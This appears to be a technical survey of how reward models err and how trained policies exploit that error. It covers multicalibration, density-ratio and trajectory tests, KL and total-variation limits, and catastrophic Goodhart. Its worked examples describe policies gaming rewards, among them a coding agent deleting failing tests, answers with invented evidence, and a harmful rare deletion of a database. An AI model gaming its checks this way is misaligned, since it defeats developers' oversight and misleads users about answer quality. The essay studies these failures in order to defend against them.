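A computer can try every test if the class is a list of a few thousand. For a richer class, such as all small decision trees, it needs a learning algorithm to find a failing group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing, even if no rule in the class is fully right. For many rich classes nobody knows an efficient method with guarantees, so in practice developers rely on algorithms that usually work but can miss a failing group.

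### From graded human answers to the policy

So far the graded answers have all come from people, while gaming concerns the answers that the policy writes. The density ratio w connects the two. It says how many times likelier an answer is under the policy than under the reference distribution. As long as the policy never writes an answer that has zero probability under the reference, its average error is a weighted average over reference answers:

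E_policy[e] = E_reference[w × e]

The gain from error is this average minus the reference's own average error. Since w always averages 1 under the reference, the gain equals

E_reference[(w − 1) × e]

which is the covariance of w and e. The policy gains from error to the extent that training has made overrated answers likelier and underrated ones less likely.

The formula gives two ways to keep gaming small. The first is for the policy to match people, which is what an indistinguishability check tests. Then w is close to 1, and the reward model's error has little effect, however large it is. The second is to make the error unrelated to w, so that the policy can differ a great deal from people without gaining from error.

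Multiaccuracy provides the second kind of protection if the collection contains w/W, where W is the largest value of w. Because w/W lies between 0 and 1, it can serve as a test, or as a group to which answers belong by degrees. If the average of (w/W) × e over the reference answers is at most α in size, the policy's average error is at most αW.

Suppose that in the example where every answer scores 0.8, a policy learns to cite a source in every answer, and its answers have the same distribution as the human answers that cite one. One human answer in five cites a source, so w is 5 for those answers and 0 for the rest. W is 5, so w/W is 1 for answers that cite a source. Since e averages 0.20 over those answers, the average of (w/W) × e over all human answers is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, and multiplying by W gives 0.20. The policy still scores 0.8, but graders approve only 60% of its answers.

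The definitions, the equivalence theorems, the correction algorithm and the general form of the density-ratio argument all come from the literature on prediction. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that a predictor trained on one population stays accurate on another if its class of functions can closely approximate the density ratio between them. We can apply this theorem to reward models by treating the change from human writers to a trained policy as a change of population. This is sound if the grader's verdict depends only on the question and the answer, not on who wrote it.

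Calculating w from a few features of an answer is less safe. If the policy invents its references, its answers with references are much worse than people's. The ratio is still 5 for answers with references as a group, but it is far higher for those with invented references, which people rarely write. A collection that contains only the group of answers with references would underestimate the gaming, possibly by a lot.

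This approach lets developers reuse the graded reference answers for every policy they train, whereas grading one policy's answers tells them little about the next policy. They also need w, which they can't calculate directly for human references because no formula gives the probability that a person writes a particular answer. If the reference is a base policy, they can calculate w for each answer from the two models' probabilities.

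The largest ratio can be very large, though. If training makes each word of a 500-word answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times more likely. Keeping the average error below 0.05 would then require an α of about 0.0003. A bound based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the average of w² instead of the maximum of w, is often more useful.

### Why individual scores matter in training

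Reward training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the density ratio w tends to rise with the score. The relationship is exact in one standard case, where developers penalise a policy for moving away from the base policy it started as. Under the usual penalty, the ideal policy's probability for each answer is the base policy's probability times e^(R̃/β), rescaled so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base policy is the reference, w therefore depends only on the question and the score.

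The earlier reward model gives 1 to half of the answers and 0 to the other half, and graders would approve half of the answers in each group. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy writes answers scored 1 about 88% of the time. Its average score rises from 0.50 to 0.88, while graders still approve half of its answers. The gain from error is therefore 0.38, even though the reward model was multiaccurate on the set of all answers.

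Multicalibration does prevent it. Suppose C contains groups of questions that share the same rescaling factor, so all answers with a given score in such a group have the same w. If the average error at each score in each group is at most α, the policy's average error is also at most α, however large w becomes. The factor W disappears because the guarantee holds for each group and score separately, regardless of how often the policy's answers fall there.

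The weak point of this argument is its exemption for rare scores. The highest scores may be so rare among the base policy's answers that a tester with a few thousand grades cannot check them, yet training makes those scores common. A tester should therefore oversample high-scoring answers for grading. Real training also only approximates the ideal policy, so the trained policy's ratio will depend on other features of the answer, such as phrases that happened to be easy to learn, and the tests have to cover those too.

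### One predictor for many goals

Developers often don't know in advance how a reward model's estimates will be used. Suppose two companies each show users an answer only if its expected benefit is positive. If one company counts a wrong answer as three times as bad as a right one is good, it should show answers with more than a 75% chance of being right. If the other counts the two equally, its threshold is 50%.

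Using the reward model that gives every answer 0.8, the first company would show all of them. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −3, it would gain 0.40 on average from each uncited answer and lose 0.60 on each cited one, for an average of 0.20 per question. The crude rule "withhold answers with citations" would raise that average to 0.32. With corrected scores of 0.60 for cited answers and 0.85 for uncited ones, the first company would withhold cited answers and the second would show everything, which is the best choice for each.

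A predictor that works for many goals at once in this way is an omnipredictor. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines the term relative to a class of competing rules and a collection of loss functions, each of which assigns a loss to every combination of decision and outcome. For every loss function in the collection, someone who treats the predictions as true and makes the best decision accordingly must do at most ε worse than the best competing rule for that loss function.

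Gopalan and colleagues' proof again uses simulated verdicts. If a computer drew the verdicts from the predictions, decisions based on the predictions would be the best possible, whatever the loss function. The proof turns each pair of a loss function and a competing rule into a test, which measures how much worse the rule does than the predictor. If none of these tests can distinguish real verdicts from simulated ones, the predictor's decisions must do nearly as well as the competing rules, or better, on real verdicts.

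They also show that full multicalibration is often unnecessary. Overall calibration and multiaccuracy over the competing rules are enough for the loss functions used in linear and logistic regression. When the rules output only yes or no, these two properties are enough for essentially any bounded loss function. Their algorithm for this weaker standard alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating the scores, and takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone.

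Omniprediction resembles the earlier result about rewards that are weighted sums of known tests, where matching the tests protects a developer who doesn't know the weights. With omniprediction, the developer doesn't need to know how serious different mistakes are. But every loss function in the definition depends on the verdict. If graders approve flattering answers, an omnipredictor will predict that approval accurately, and changing the loss function won't show whether the flattery helped the user.

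### Calibrated reward models in practice

A standard reward model does not output the probability that an answer is good. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the model's predictions about which answer a rater prefers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) converted one widely used reward model's scores into probabilities in the obvious way. The probabilities averaged 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47. *InfAlign* (2024) defines calibration differently, requiring an answer's score to equal its rank among 100 answers to the same question, scaled from 0 to 1. A reward model trained on helpfulness data missed that target on most of ten questions, by amounts that varied by question.

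*CHARM* (2025) corrects reward models that favour answers from particular language models. It adjusts their training data using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. Retraining on the adjusted data improved results on standard benchmarks, while retraining on unadjusted data made little or no difference. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, but with notable differences between categories of question.

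*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration directly to a language-model judge, which reads two answers to a question and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Such judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from their own family of models. The paper treats each bias as a calibration error within a group. The bias towards long answers, for example, is a gap between the judge's confidence and the actual preference rate among pairs where one answer is longer.

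Their method leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its output. It gives a multicalibration algorithm the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and the algorithm searches for groups with systematic errors. Across five datasets, this reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The largest reductions from the other methods they tried were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. When the researchers gave the algorithm labels showing which pairs belonged to the three known kinds of group, the error for length fell by a further 32% on average.

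The improvement from naming the groups fits the paper's theory. The correction is guaranteed to work for a group only if the numerical summary captures either the group itself or the pattern of the judge's errors in it. For other groups, the researchers construct cases in which the bias remains even after perfect calibration. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, and the corrected judge learns any mistakes in the human preferences used to train it. The researchers tested the correction only on fixed datasets, so their results don't show how well it would work on a policy trained to maximize the corrected judge's scores.

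Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training, using a reward model that their company, FuturixAI, built. The reward model estimates the probability that a solution to a maths problem has the correct final answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 graded solutions by other language models, then froze it and trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, against it for 100 steps. The problems had known answers, so they could check all 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during training.

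Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the reward model's average error barely changed and the policy gained almost no reward from it. Accuracy on a separate set of test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the correct answers (76.9%). A policy that received random rewards reached only 72.8%.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy only on the 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, the reward model became overconfident. It gave the policy's solutions an average score of 0.28, although only 17% were correct. The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit this, because the share of wrong solutions that the reward model judged correct stayed at 9 to 10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the calibration data, which mixed problems of different difficulty.

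The share of correct answers among those the reward model scored highest also varied by kind of question. The table shows how often other language models' answers were correct when the reward model, before any calibration, scored them above 0.9.

| Kind of question | Answers scored above 0.9 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 224 | 94% |
| Following instructions | 197 | 91% |
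| Mathematics | 128 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 49 | 76% |
| Programming | 487 | 74% |

About 83% of these answers were correct overall, but accuracy differed by 20 points between general knowledge and programming. A policy trained on a mixture of tasks could raise its score by writing programs that look right but fail on unusual inputs, since a reward model that reads code without running it can't detect those failures. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred graded solutions for the hard maths problems. When they refitted the programming scores on 100 graded answers, the average calibration error fell from 0.142 to 0.090.

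## Comparing whole trajectories and not only single steps

So far, each sample has been one question with one answer. Many policies act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. A chatbot's reply affects what the user says next, and a coding agent's edit changes the program it works on. Researchers call a complete run of situations and actions a trajectory.

A tester can compare a policy with people in two ways. The first is to replay a recorded human run up to some point, have the policy choose the next action, and compare that with what the person did. The second is to let the policy act from the start and compare its complete runs with people's. Replaying is easier and safer, because the tester needs only recordings and the policy's choices are never carried out. But the recorded histories contain only human mistakes, so replaying doesn't test how the policy acts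 after making mistakes of its own.

A policy can therefore game its reward model in situations that a replay never reaches. Suppose a reward model scores a coding agent by whether the program's tests pass, and the agent deletes any test that still fails after an hour of work. If the people in the recordings always got their tests to pass within an hour, no replay of their work reaches the point where the agent would delete one.

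### Three kinds of moment

Swamy and colleagues also sort the moments discussed earlier into three classes. They consider runs of T steps, with a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. Two of the classes use Q-values. A Q-value is the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a situation and then following a particular policy, so it includes the action's later effects.

- **Reward moments** are averages over complete runs. The tester compares the policy's average in its own runs with people's average in theirs.
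- **Off-policy Q moments** compare actions in situations that people reached. The tester scores what the policy would do there against what the person did.
- **On-policy Q moments** compare actions in situations that the policy reached. The tester scores what the policy did there against what a person would do.

The bound for reward moments takes only a few steps to derive. The gap in total reward between people and the policy is the sum of the gaps at each step:

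J(people) − J(policy) = Σₜ (people's average reward at step t − the policy's average reward at step t)

Rescaling a reward r between −1 and 1 to (r + 1)/2 gives a test between 0 and 1. If that test's advantage, averaged over the T steps, is at most ε, the average rewards per step differ by at most 2ε, and the totals differ by at most 2εT. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The same argument applies to the reward-model error e. If e also lies between −1 and 1 and the class contains it, the policy in this example can gain at most 2 points from error over a whole run.

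For off-policy Q moments, imagine that the policy makes every choice in a run. Now let a person make the first choice and the policy the rest, then let the person make the first two, and continue until the person makes all of them. Each swap changes one action, in a situation that a person reached, and the policy finishes the run. The swap therefore changes the expected total by the difference between two of the policy's Q-values, and the T changes add up to the whole gap:

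J(people) − J(policy) = Σₜ E[Q(sₜ, person's action) − Q(sₜ, policy's action)]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t of a human run. Q-values range from −T to T, so turning one into a test with values between 0 and 1 requires dividing by 2T. An advantage of ε then allows a difference of 2εT at each step and 2εT² in total. With the same numbers, the total bound is 200, which is the largest gap possible, so it guarantees nothing.

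For on-policy Q moments, the situations come from the policy's runs, and the Q-values measure the expected total if a person takes over after the action. The bound depends on what Swamy and colleagues call recoverability, written H, which limits how much a single action can change the total if a person makes every later choice. If the policy's actions lower the total by at most εH per step on average, the total gap over T steps is at most εHT.

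| Moments | What the tester needs | Bound on the gap | With T = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Recordings of people, and an environment to run the policy in | 2εT | 2 |
| Off-policy Q | Recordings of people | 2εT² | 200 |
| On-policy Q | An environment, and a person to ask | εHT | 2 if H = 2, 200 if H = 200 |

The test needs the real environment or an accurate simulator. For a chatbot, that means real users or a convincing imitation of them. Having a person available to ask is often the most expensive requirement, but if the reference is a base policy, the tester can run it from any situation the trained policy reaches.

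### CLIFF and LOOP

Swamy and colleagues use two small environments to show when these bounds matter. In CLIFF, one wrong action takes the policy over the edge, into a state it can never leave. Suppose each step on the path earns 1, and each step from the fall onwards earns −1. People stay on the path and earn 100 over 100 steps. A policy that steps off the edge at the start of every run earns −100, even if it would keep to the path when placed further along.

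On human histories, this policy takes the same action as people at 99 steps out of 100. A test that detects stepping off the edge returns 1 on 1% of the policy's actions and on none of the human actions, so its advantage is 0.01. No other test can do better, because the actions differ at only one step. The policy therefore passes every replay test at ε = 0.01, even though its total is the worst possible.

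A test on complete runs distinguishes the policy from people. If the test scores 1 for staying on the path and 0 for falling off, people average 1 and the policy averages 0. To pass at ε = 0.01, a policy could fall at the start of no more than 1% of its runs, which would lower its average score by at most 0.01 × 200 = 2 points.

In LOOP, the aim is to stay in one state. A wrong move leads to a second state, and a single right move leads back. People never visit the second state, so their recordings don't show what to do there. A policy that goes there at the start and keeps choosing wrongly loses nearly all the reward, yet replay tests again show an advantage of only 0.01. Asking a person what they would do in the second state helps here, because they would move back, so the policy's action is wrong at almost every step. A person who takes over after a wrong move loses only one step's reward,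 at most 2, so H = 2 and passing this test guarantees a gap of at most 2.

Asking a person does not help in CLIFF. After the fall, all actions are equally bad, so the person has nothing to correct. Only the first action counts against the policy. It loses 200 points, an average of 2 per step over the run, which is exactly 1% of H = 200, so the policy passes.

Few real policies fail at the start of every run, but rare mistakes have a similar effect if they are permanent. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates this effect for a policy that errs with probability ε at each step and loses every step from its first error onward. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the policy loses about 37 steps on average. To keep the chance of a permanent mistake below 1% per run, its error rate must be below about one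 in 10,000 steps for runs of 100 steps, and about one in a million for runs of 10,000 steps.

These are worst cases. With enough data, copying the expert's actions was sufficient to match the expert's performance in two of Swamy and colleagues' simulated control tasks.

A test can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, even in the right situations. In another of their tasks, an expert flies a drone through a forest and passes trees on either side. A policy that matched the expert's average steering flew straight into a tree. Training with DAgger, which collects the expert's corrections in situations the policy reaches, did not fix this because the policy still matched the average. A method that used moments measuring swerving in either direction got through the forest.

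### Adding up the differences along a run

A tester can learn more about complete runs from human histories by adding up the differences instead of averaging them. One suitable measure is log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the policy gave to an action. Its sum over a human run is −ln of the probability that the policy would have made all the same choices.

The policy that always steps off the edge gives probability 0 to the person's first action, so its log loss is infinite. A policy with a 1% chance of a permanent mistake at each step has a log loss of only 0.01 per step, but over 100 steps this adds up to 1.0, which means a 37% chance of getting through the whole run as a person would.

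Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use this property in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* to improve on the quadratic bound. They study policies trained to minimise log loss on an expert's recordings. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the family of policies being trained includes the expert's, the gap grows at most in proportion to T. They also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they rescaled rewards to allow for length, the gap did not widen with longer runs.

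Two of these conditions are doubtful for chatbots. People give different answers to the same question, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when experts vary like this, unless the expert can recover from mistakes. The tester also can't tell how much of the log loss comes from people's unpredictability and how much from the policy's errors.

The other doubtful condition is that the family of policies being trained includes the expert, since no neural network is likely to write exactly as people do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies what happens when this condition fails. Errors can then build up again over the trajectory. Better methods can avoid this in principle, but the paper proves a limit on how much any computationally efficient method can improve.

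### What next-token training guarantees

Language models learn by predicting one token at a time from the real text before it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that this training can be enough to make the model's passages indistinguishable from the training text over much longer stretches than a single token.

Each of their tests takes a prefix and the k tokens that follow it, and returns 0 or 1. At each position in a document, the model writes its own next k tokens from the same prefix. The test's advantage is its average value on the model's tokens minus its value on the document's real ones, averaged over all positions and over documents from the training distribution.

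The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a working memory. Fix a window k, a tolerance ε, and limits on the tests' size and running time. Minimising next-token loss then produces, with probability at least 0.9, a model on which no test within those limits has an advantage above ε. If the largest test has ℓ nodes, the model needs at most a constant times

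(k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k)

nodes, however long the documents are. Halving ε multiplies this by 16, and doubling the window multiplies it by between 4 and 8.

The proof uses boosting, which improves a model using a test that distinguishes its outputs from real ones. Suppose a test for invented references flags 20% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones, so its advantage α is 0.10. Boosting multiplies the probability of each flagged continuation by e^−α, about 0.90, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The test then flags about 18% of the model's continuations. Cao and Vempala apply this to a set of non-overlapping windows and show that the next-token loss falls by at least α²/4k per token. The previous section's method for correcting reward models also repairs a predictor using the test it failed.

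Developers can rule out a test with an advantage above ε without knowing what the test is. The boosted model is only slightly larger than the original, so they can train the best model of one size and the best model of the next size up. If such a test existed for the smaller model, boosting would have made the larger model's loss at least ε²/4k lower. If the loss falls by less than that, no such test exists. The loss can fall by ε²/4k or more only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, so if developers pick a size at random from a wide enough range, the fall to the next size will usually be smaller than ε²/4k.

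Because the prefixes all come from the training text, the theorem covers the 50 tokens that follow any point in a human document, but not the 50 that follow 5,000 of the model's own. Cao and Vempala present the result as an answer to the worry that errors accumulate in long documents, because the bound doesn't depend on length. But the result addresses that worry only within each window, because every window starts from human text.

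We could try to extend the guarantee by replacing real text with the model's, one window at a time, as in the derivation for off-policy Q moments. A document of 5,000 tokens has 100 windows of 50 tokens, so the differences would add up to at most about 100ε. But each test in that argument has to predict how the model will finish the document, which may take a computation as large as the model, and the theorem allows the model to be much larger than the tests.

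The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each model size, which real training may not do, and the model's running time can grow exponentially with k. Most importantly for gaming, the theorem describes a model trained only to predict text. Training on a reward model changes the probabilities to raise reward, so the guarantee covers at most the base policy.

### Matching actions and matching runs in practice

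Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from a base policy, and compared two versions of the penalty. Action matching penalises differences between the trained and base policies' action probabilities in the situations that the trained policy reaches. Occupancy matching penalises differences between their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there over a whole run.

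The occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the researchers used a neural network as the test, as GAIL does. The network's output estimates the density ratio, and the penalty lowers the reward for steps that are more likely under the trained policy.

Two of the five environments were the traffic simulation and the chatbot described earlier. In the others, the proxies were also plausible but incomplete:

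- A pandemic policy sets lockdown restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- A glucose policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin first.
- A robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered.

The table gives each policy's median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

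| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action matching | Occupancy matching | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action matching | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

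Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the base policy. The penalties differed most clearly in glucose control. Action matching prevented the collapse but gave no improvement over the base policy, while occupancy matching achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looks normal, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels would therefore reveal harm that comparing doses would mostly miss.

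In traffic, action matching did almost as well as occupancy matching. An occupancy penalty that covered only the situations visited, and not the actions taken, left the traffic policy at −2.18, barely better than the base policy. The table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not measure. Occupancy matching tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so the choice of strength should matter less.

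In the pandemic simulation, occupancy matching achieved only about 11% of the possible improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object to all defences of this kind, which keep a policy close to a safe reference, because they can also block legitimate improvement. The pandemic result is consistent with that objection but doesn't prove that the penalty held the policy back.

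Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no general penalty on action differences can rule out reward hacking. In their example, a policy can leave a good state for a bad one and never return. The true reward is higher in the good state and the proxy is higher in the bad one, but the two rewards match often enough elsewhere to stay positively correlated.

Suppose the base policy leaves the good state with a 1% chance at each step and the trained policy with a 2% chance, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but the share of time spent in the bad state, weighted the same way, rises from a half to two-thirds. A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the same thing will happen in some environment with smaller chances of leaving the good state and longer runs.

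For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the two penalties are identical, because the questions come from a fixed source and the policy can't influence which ones it faces. The KL divergences are equal even if we treat each token as a separate action, because the text so far records every earlier choice. What the previous sections said about single answers therefore still holds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

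### When better prediction means worse behaviour

Replay tests can rank policies in the wrong order. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings. If it can see the dashboard, it can predict braking from the brake light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. These predictions are accurate on recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to watch the road instead, and drives better.

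This is causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes something that accompanies an expert's action for the cause of that action. To produce it deliberately, de Haan and colleagues displayed the expert's previous action on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, policies that could see the previous action predicted held-out expert moves better than those that could not, but scored lower when they played.

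They also cite results by Wang and colleagues for driving in a realistic video game. One policy received the car's recent path as input and the other did not. The policy with the path predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions on average against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the policy that a replay test would have ranked second did better on all three driving measures.

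Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls one common form the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its last action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues write that causally confused policies have low error on recordings but perform poorly once they control the system.

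A chatbot could make a similar mistake, because its own earlier replies are part of the history. Suppose people who cite a source in one reply usually cite one in the next, because the conversation is about a well-documented subject. A policy could learn to cite a source because its previous reply cited one, and still match people's replies on every human transcript. In its own conversations, one unnecessary citation would lead to more. If the reward model overrates citations, the policy would collect unearned reward at each turn, and a tester who used only human transcripts would miss it.

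Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review the known cases and find no general fix except asking the expert during training, which is expensive. Otherwise, each case has needed its own fix. They add that some researchers blame feedback between a policy's actions and the situations it later faces, rather than causal confusion. Under either explanation, the failure appears only when the policy acts for itself.

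Guo and colleagues trained a small network on an operator's interventions to correct a robot's movements. If the network receives the robot's planned movement as an input, it can learn to cancel the plan and imitate the operator from scratch, which is too hard for a small network with little data. So they removed that input. With two hours of human data, their method raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

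## Setting the tolerance: how large a difference still matters

Every reward so far has had fixed limits, such as 0 and 1, so a small advantage allowed only a small loss. Many real harms have no such limit, so the tolerance ε controls how often a policy may depart from human behaviour, but not how much damage each departure does.

A tolerance of ε always leaves room for a policy to game its reward model with probability ε. Suppose a coding agent works exactly as people do in 99% of its runs, and in the other 1% it deletes the tests its program fails. Because the agent differs from people in only 1% of runs, no check that returns a number from 0 to 1 can have an advantage above 0.01. The agent therefore passes every such check at ε = 0.01, even one that detects deleted tests.

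Whether a 1% rate of gamed runs matters depends on how much harm each one does. If a gamed run causes a loss of 1 on the reward scale, the average loss per run is 0.01. If the agent instead deletes a customer's database, a loss of 10,000, the average is 100. Developers who can accept an average loss of 0.01 can set the tolerance ε at 0.01 in the first case, but need one in a million in the second. The tolerance should be no larger than the acceptable average loss divided by the worst possible loss.

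### What a reward maximiser does with its allowance

The largest advantage that any test with values from 0 to 1 can have is the total variation distance between policy and people. A check that allows every such test therefore limits total variation. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy that maximizes proxy reward within such a limit takes an action more often than the reference does only if that action is optimal for the proxy. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of trusted people.

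Moving 1% of the probability uses up 1% of the tolerance wherever it goes, so a policy that maximizes its score moves all of it to the highest-scoring kind of answer. Suppose people give a careful answer 60% of the time and a hasty one 40% of the time, and never invent evidence. The reward model scores careful answers at 0.7, hasty ones at 0.5 and invented evidence at 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the policy can shift 1% of its answers away from hasty ones. Replacing them with careful answers would raise its average score by 0.002, whereas inventing evidence would raise it by 0.005. The highest-scoring policy therefore invents evidence in 1% of its answers and gives careful answers as often as people do.

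Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a trained policy may use some of the permitted difference to give better answers. But developers limit total variation because they distrust the proxy's highest scores, and the optimal policy moves as much probability as the limit allows onto the outputs with those scores.

Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence a better safeguard. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio w over the policy's answers. If people never invent evidence, w is infinite for any answer that does, so a policy that sometimes invents evidence has an infinite KL divergence from human answers. Any finite limit on KL divergence therefore rules out invented evidence completely.

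### Closeness in KL does not chain

This protection requires the probabilities that people give to their answers, which nobody has. Developers therefore penalise KL from an imitator, a model trained to predict what people write. In total variation, if the policy is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to people, the policy is also close to people, because its distance from them is at most the sum of the other two distances. Cohen and colleagues prove with a two-outcome example that this inference can fail completely for KL.

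Suppose people never delete a database, but the imitator gives deletion a 1% chance because its data could not rule it out. The policy copies the imitator exactly, so the KL from policy to imitator is 0. The KL from people to imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But the KL from policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes deletes a database and people never do. It stays infinite if the imitator's 1% falls to any smaller number above zero.

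The order of the two distributions matters because KL averages over the first one. Training an imitator on human data minimises the KL from people to imitator, which heavily penalises giving too little probability to things people do but barely penalises giving a little to things they never do. Reward training can then increase that small probability. Doubling the deletion rate from 1% to 2% adds only 0.004 to the policy's KL from the imitator.

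Caps on density ratios multiply. If the policy is at most 10 times as likely as the imitator to give any answer, and the imitator is at most twice as likely as people to give it, then the policy is at most 20 times as likely as people to give it. But ordinary imitation training does not put such a cap on the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps every model of the demonstrator still plausible given the data, gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is right, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a policy's KL divergence from people is at most its KL divergence from the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also prove that when an ordinary imitator gives probability to actions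 people wouldn't take, this is especially easy to exploit in situations unlike any in its data.

### Four measures on one policy

A policy can stay within a finite KL limit and make some rare answers far more common. Suppose the chance that the reward model scores a human answer above t is t⁻³, for any t from 1 upwards. Then one answer in a thousand scores above 10, one in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, and the average score is 1.5.

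A policy answers as people do 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of its answers are drawn from the human answers that score above a million. The policy gives these answers about 10¹⁵ times as often as the human reference does. They score 1.5 million on average, which raises the policy's overall average to about 1,500. A more extreme policy does the same with scores above a billion, but only once in a million answers. The table compares the two policies, with KL in nats (natural-log units).

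| Measure | How to compute it from w | 0.1% of answers above a million | One in a million above a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the average of \|w − 1\| on the reference | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| KL | average of ln w on the policy | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| Chi-squared | average of w on the policy, minus 1 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| Largest ratio | maximum of w | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |
| Average score | (reference: 1.5) | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |

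Both policies gain the same reward, but the one that games more severely is much closer to people by total variation and KL. Only chi-squared and the largest ratio rise with severity. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this happens because the measures treat large ratios differently. If an answer becomes a thousand times more likely, it counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the chi-squared average. If it becomes a million times more likely, it counts as 13.8 and 1,000,000.

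### Reward models with heavy-tailed errors

The pattern in the table holds whenever the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed on the base policy, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as t⁻³ does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in this case there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL from the base policy. The proof uses the construction above, which raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. As t grows, the gain stays at c or more while the KL shrinks to zero.

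Light tails prevent this. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, the average would be 1, and moving 0.1% of answers above a million would take about 1,000 nats. Within the 0.03 nats from the table, no policy could raise the average above about 1.3.

The danger arises when the true reward has light tails and the reward model's errors have heavy ones. A policy with a KL close to zero can then get a very high score while its true reward stays close to the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

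Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model errs only on answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from those answers, so selecting for high scores leaves the average true reward at no more than about 1.

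To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked close to normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also light-tailed.

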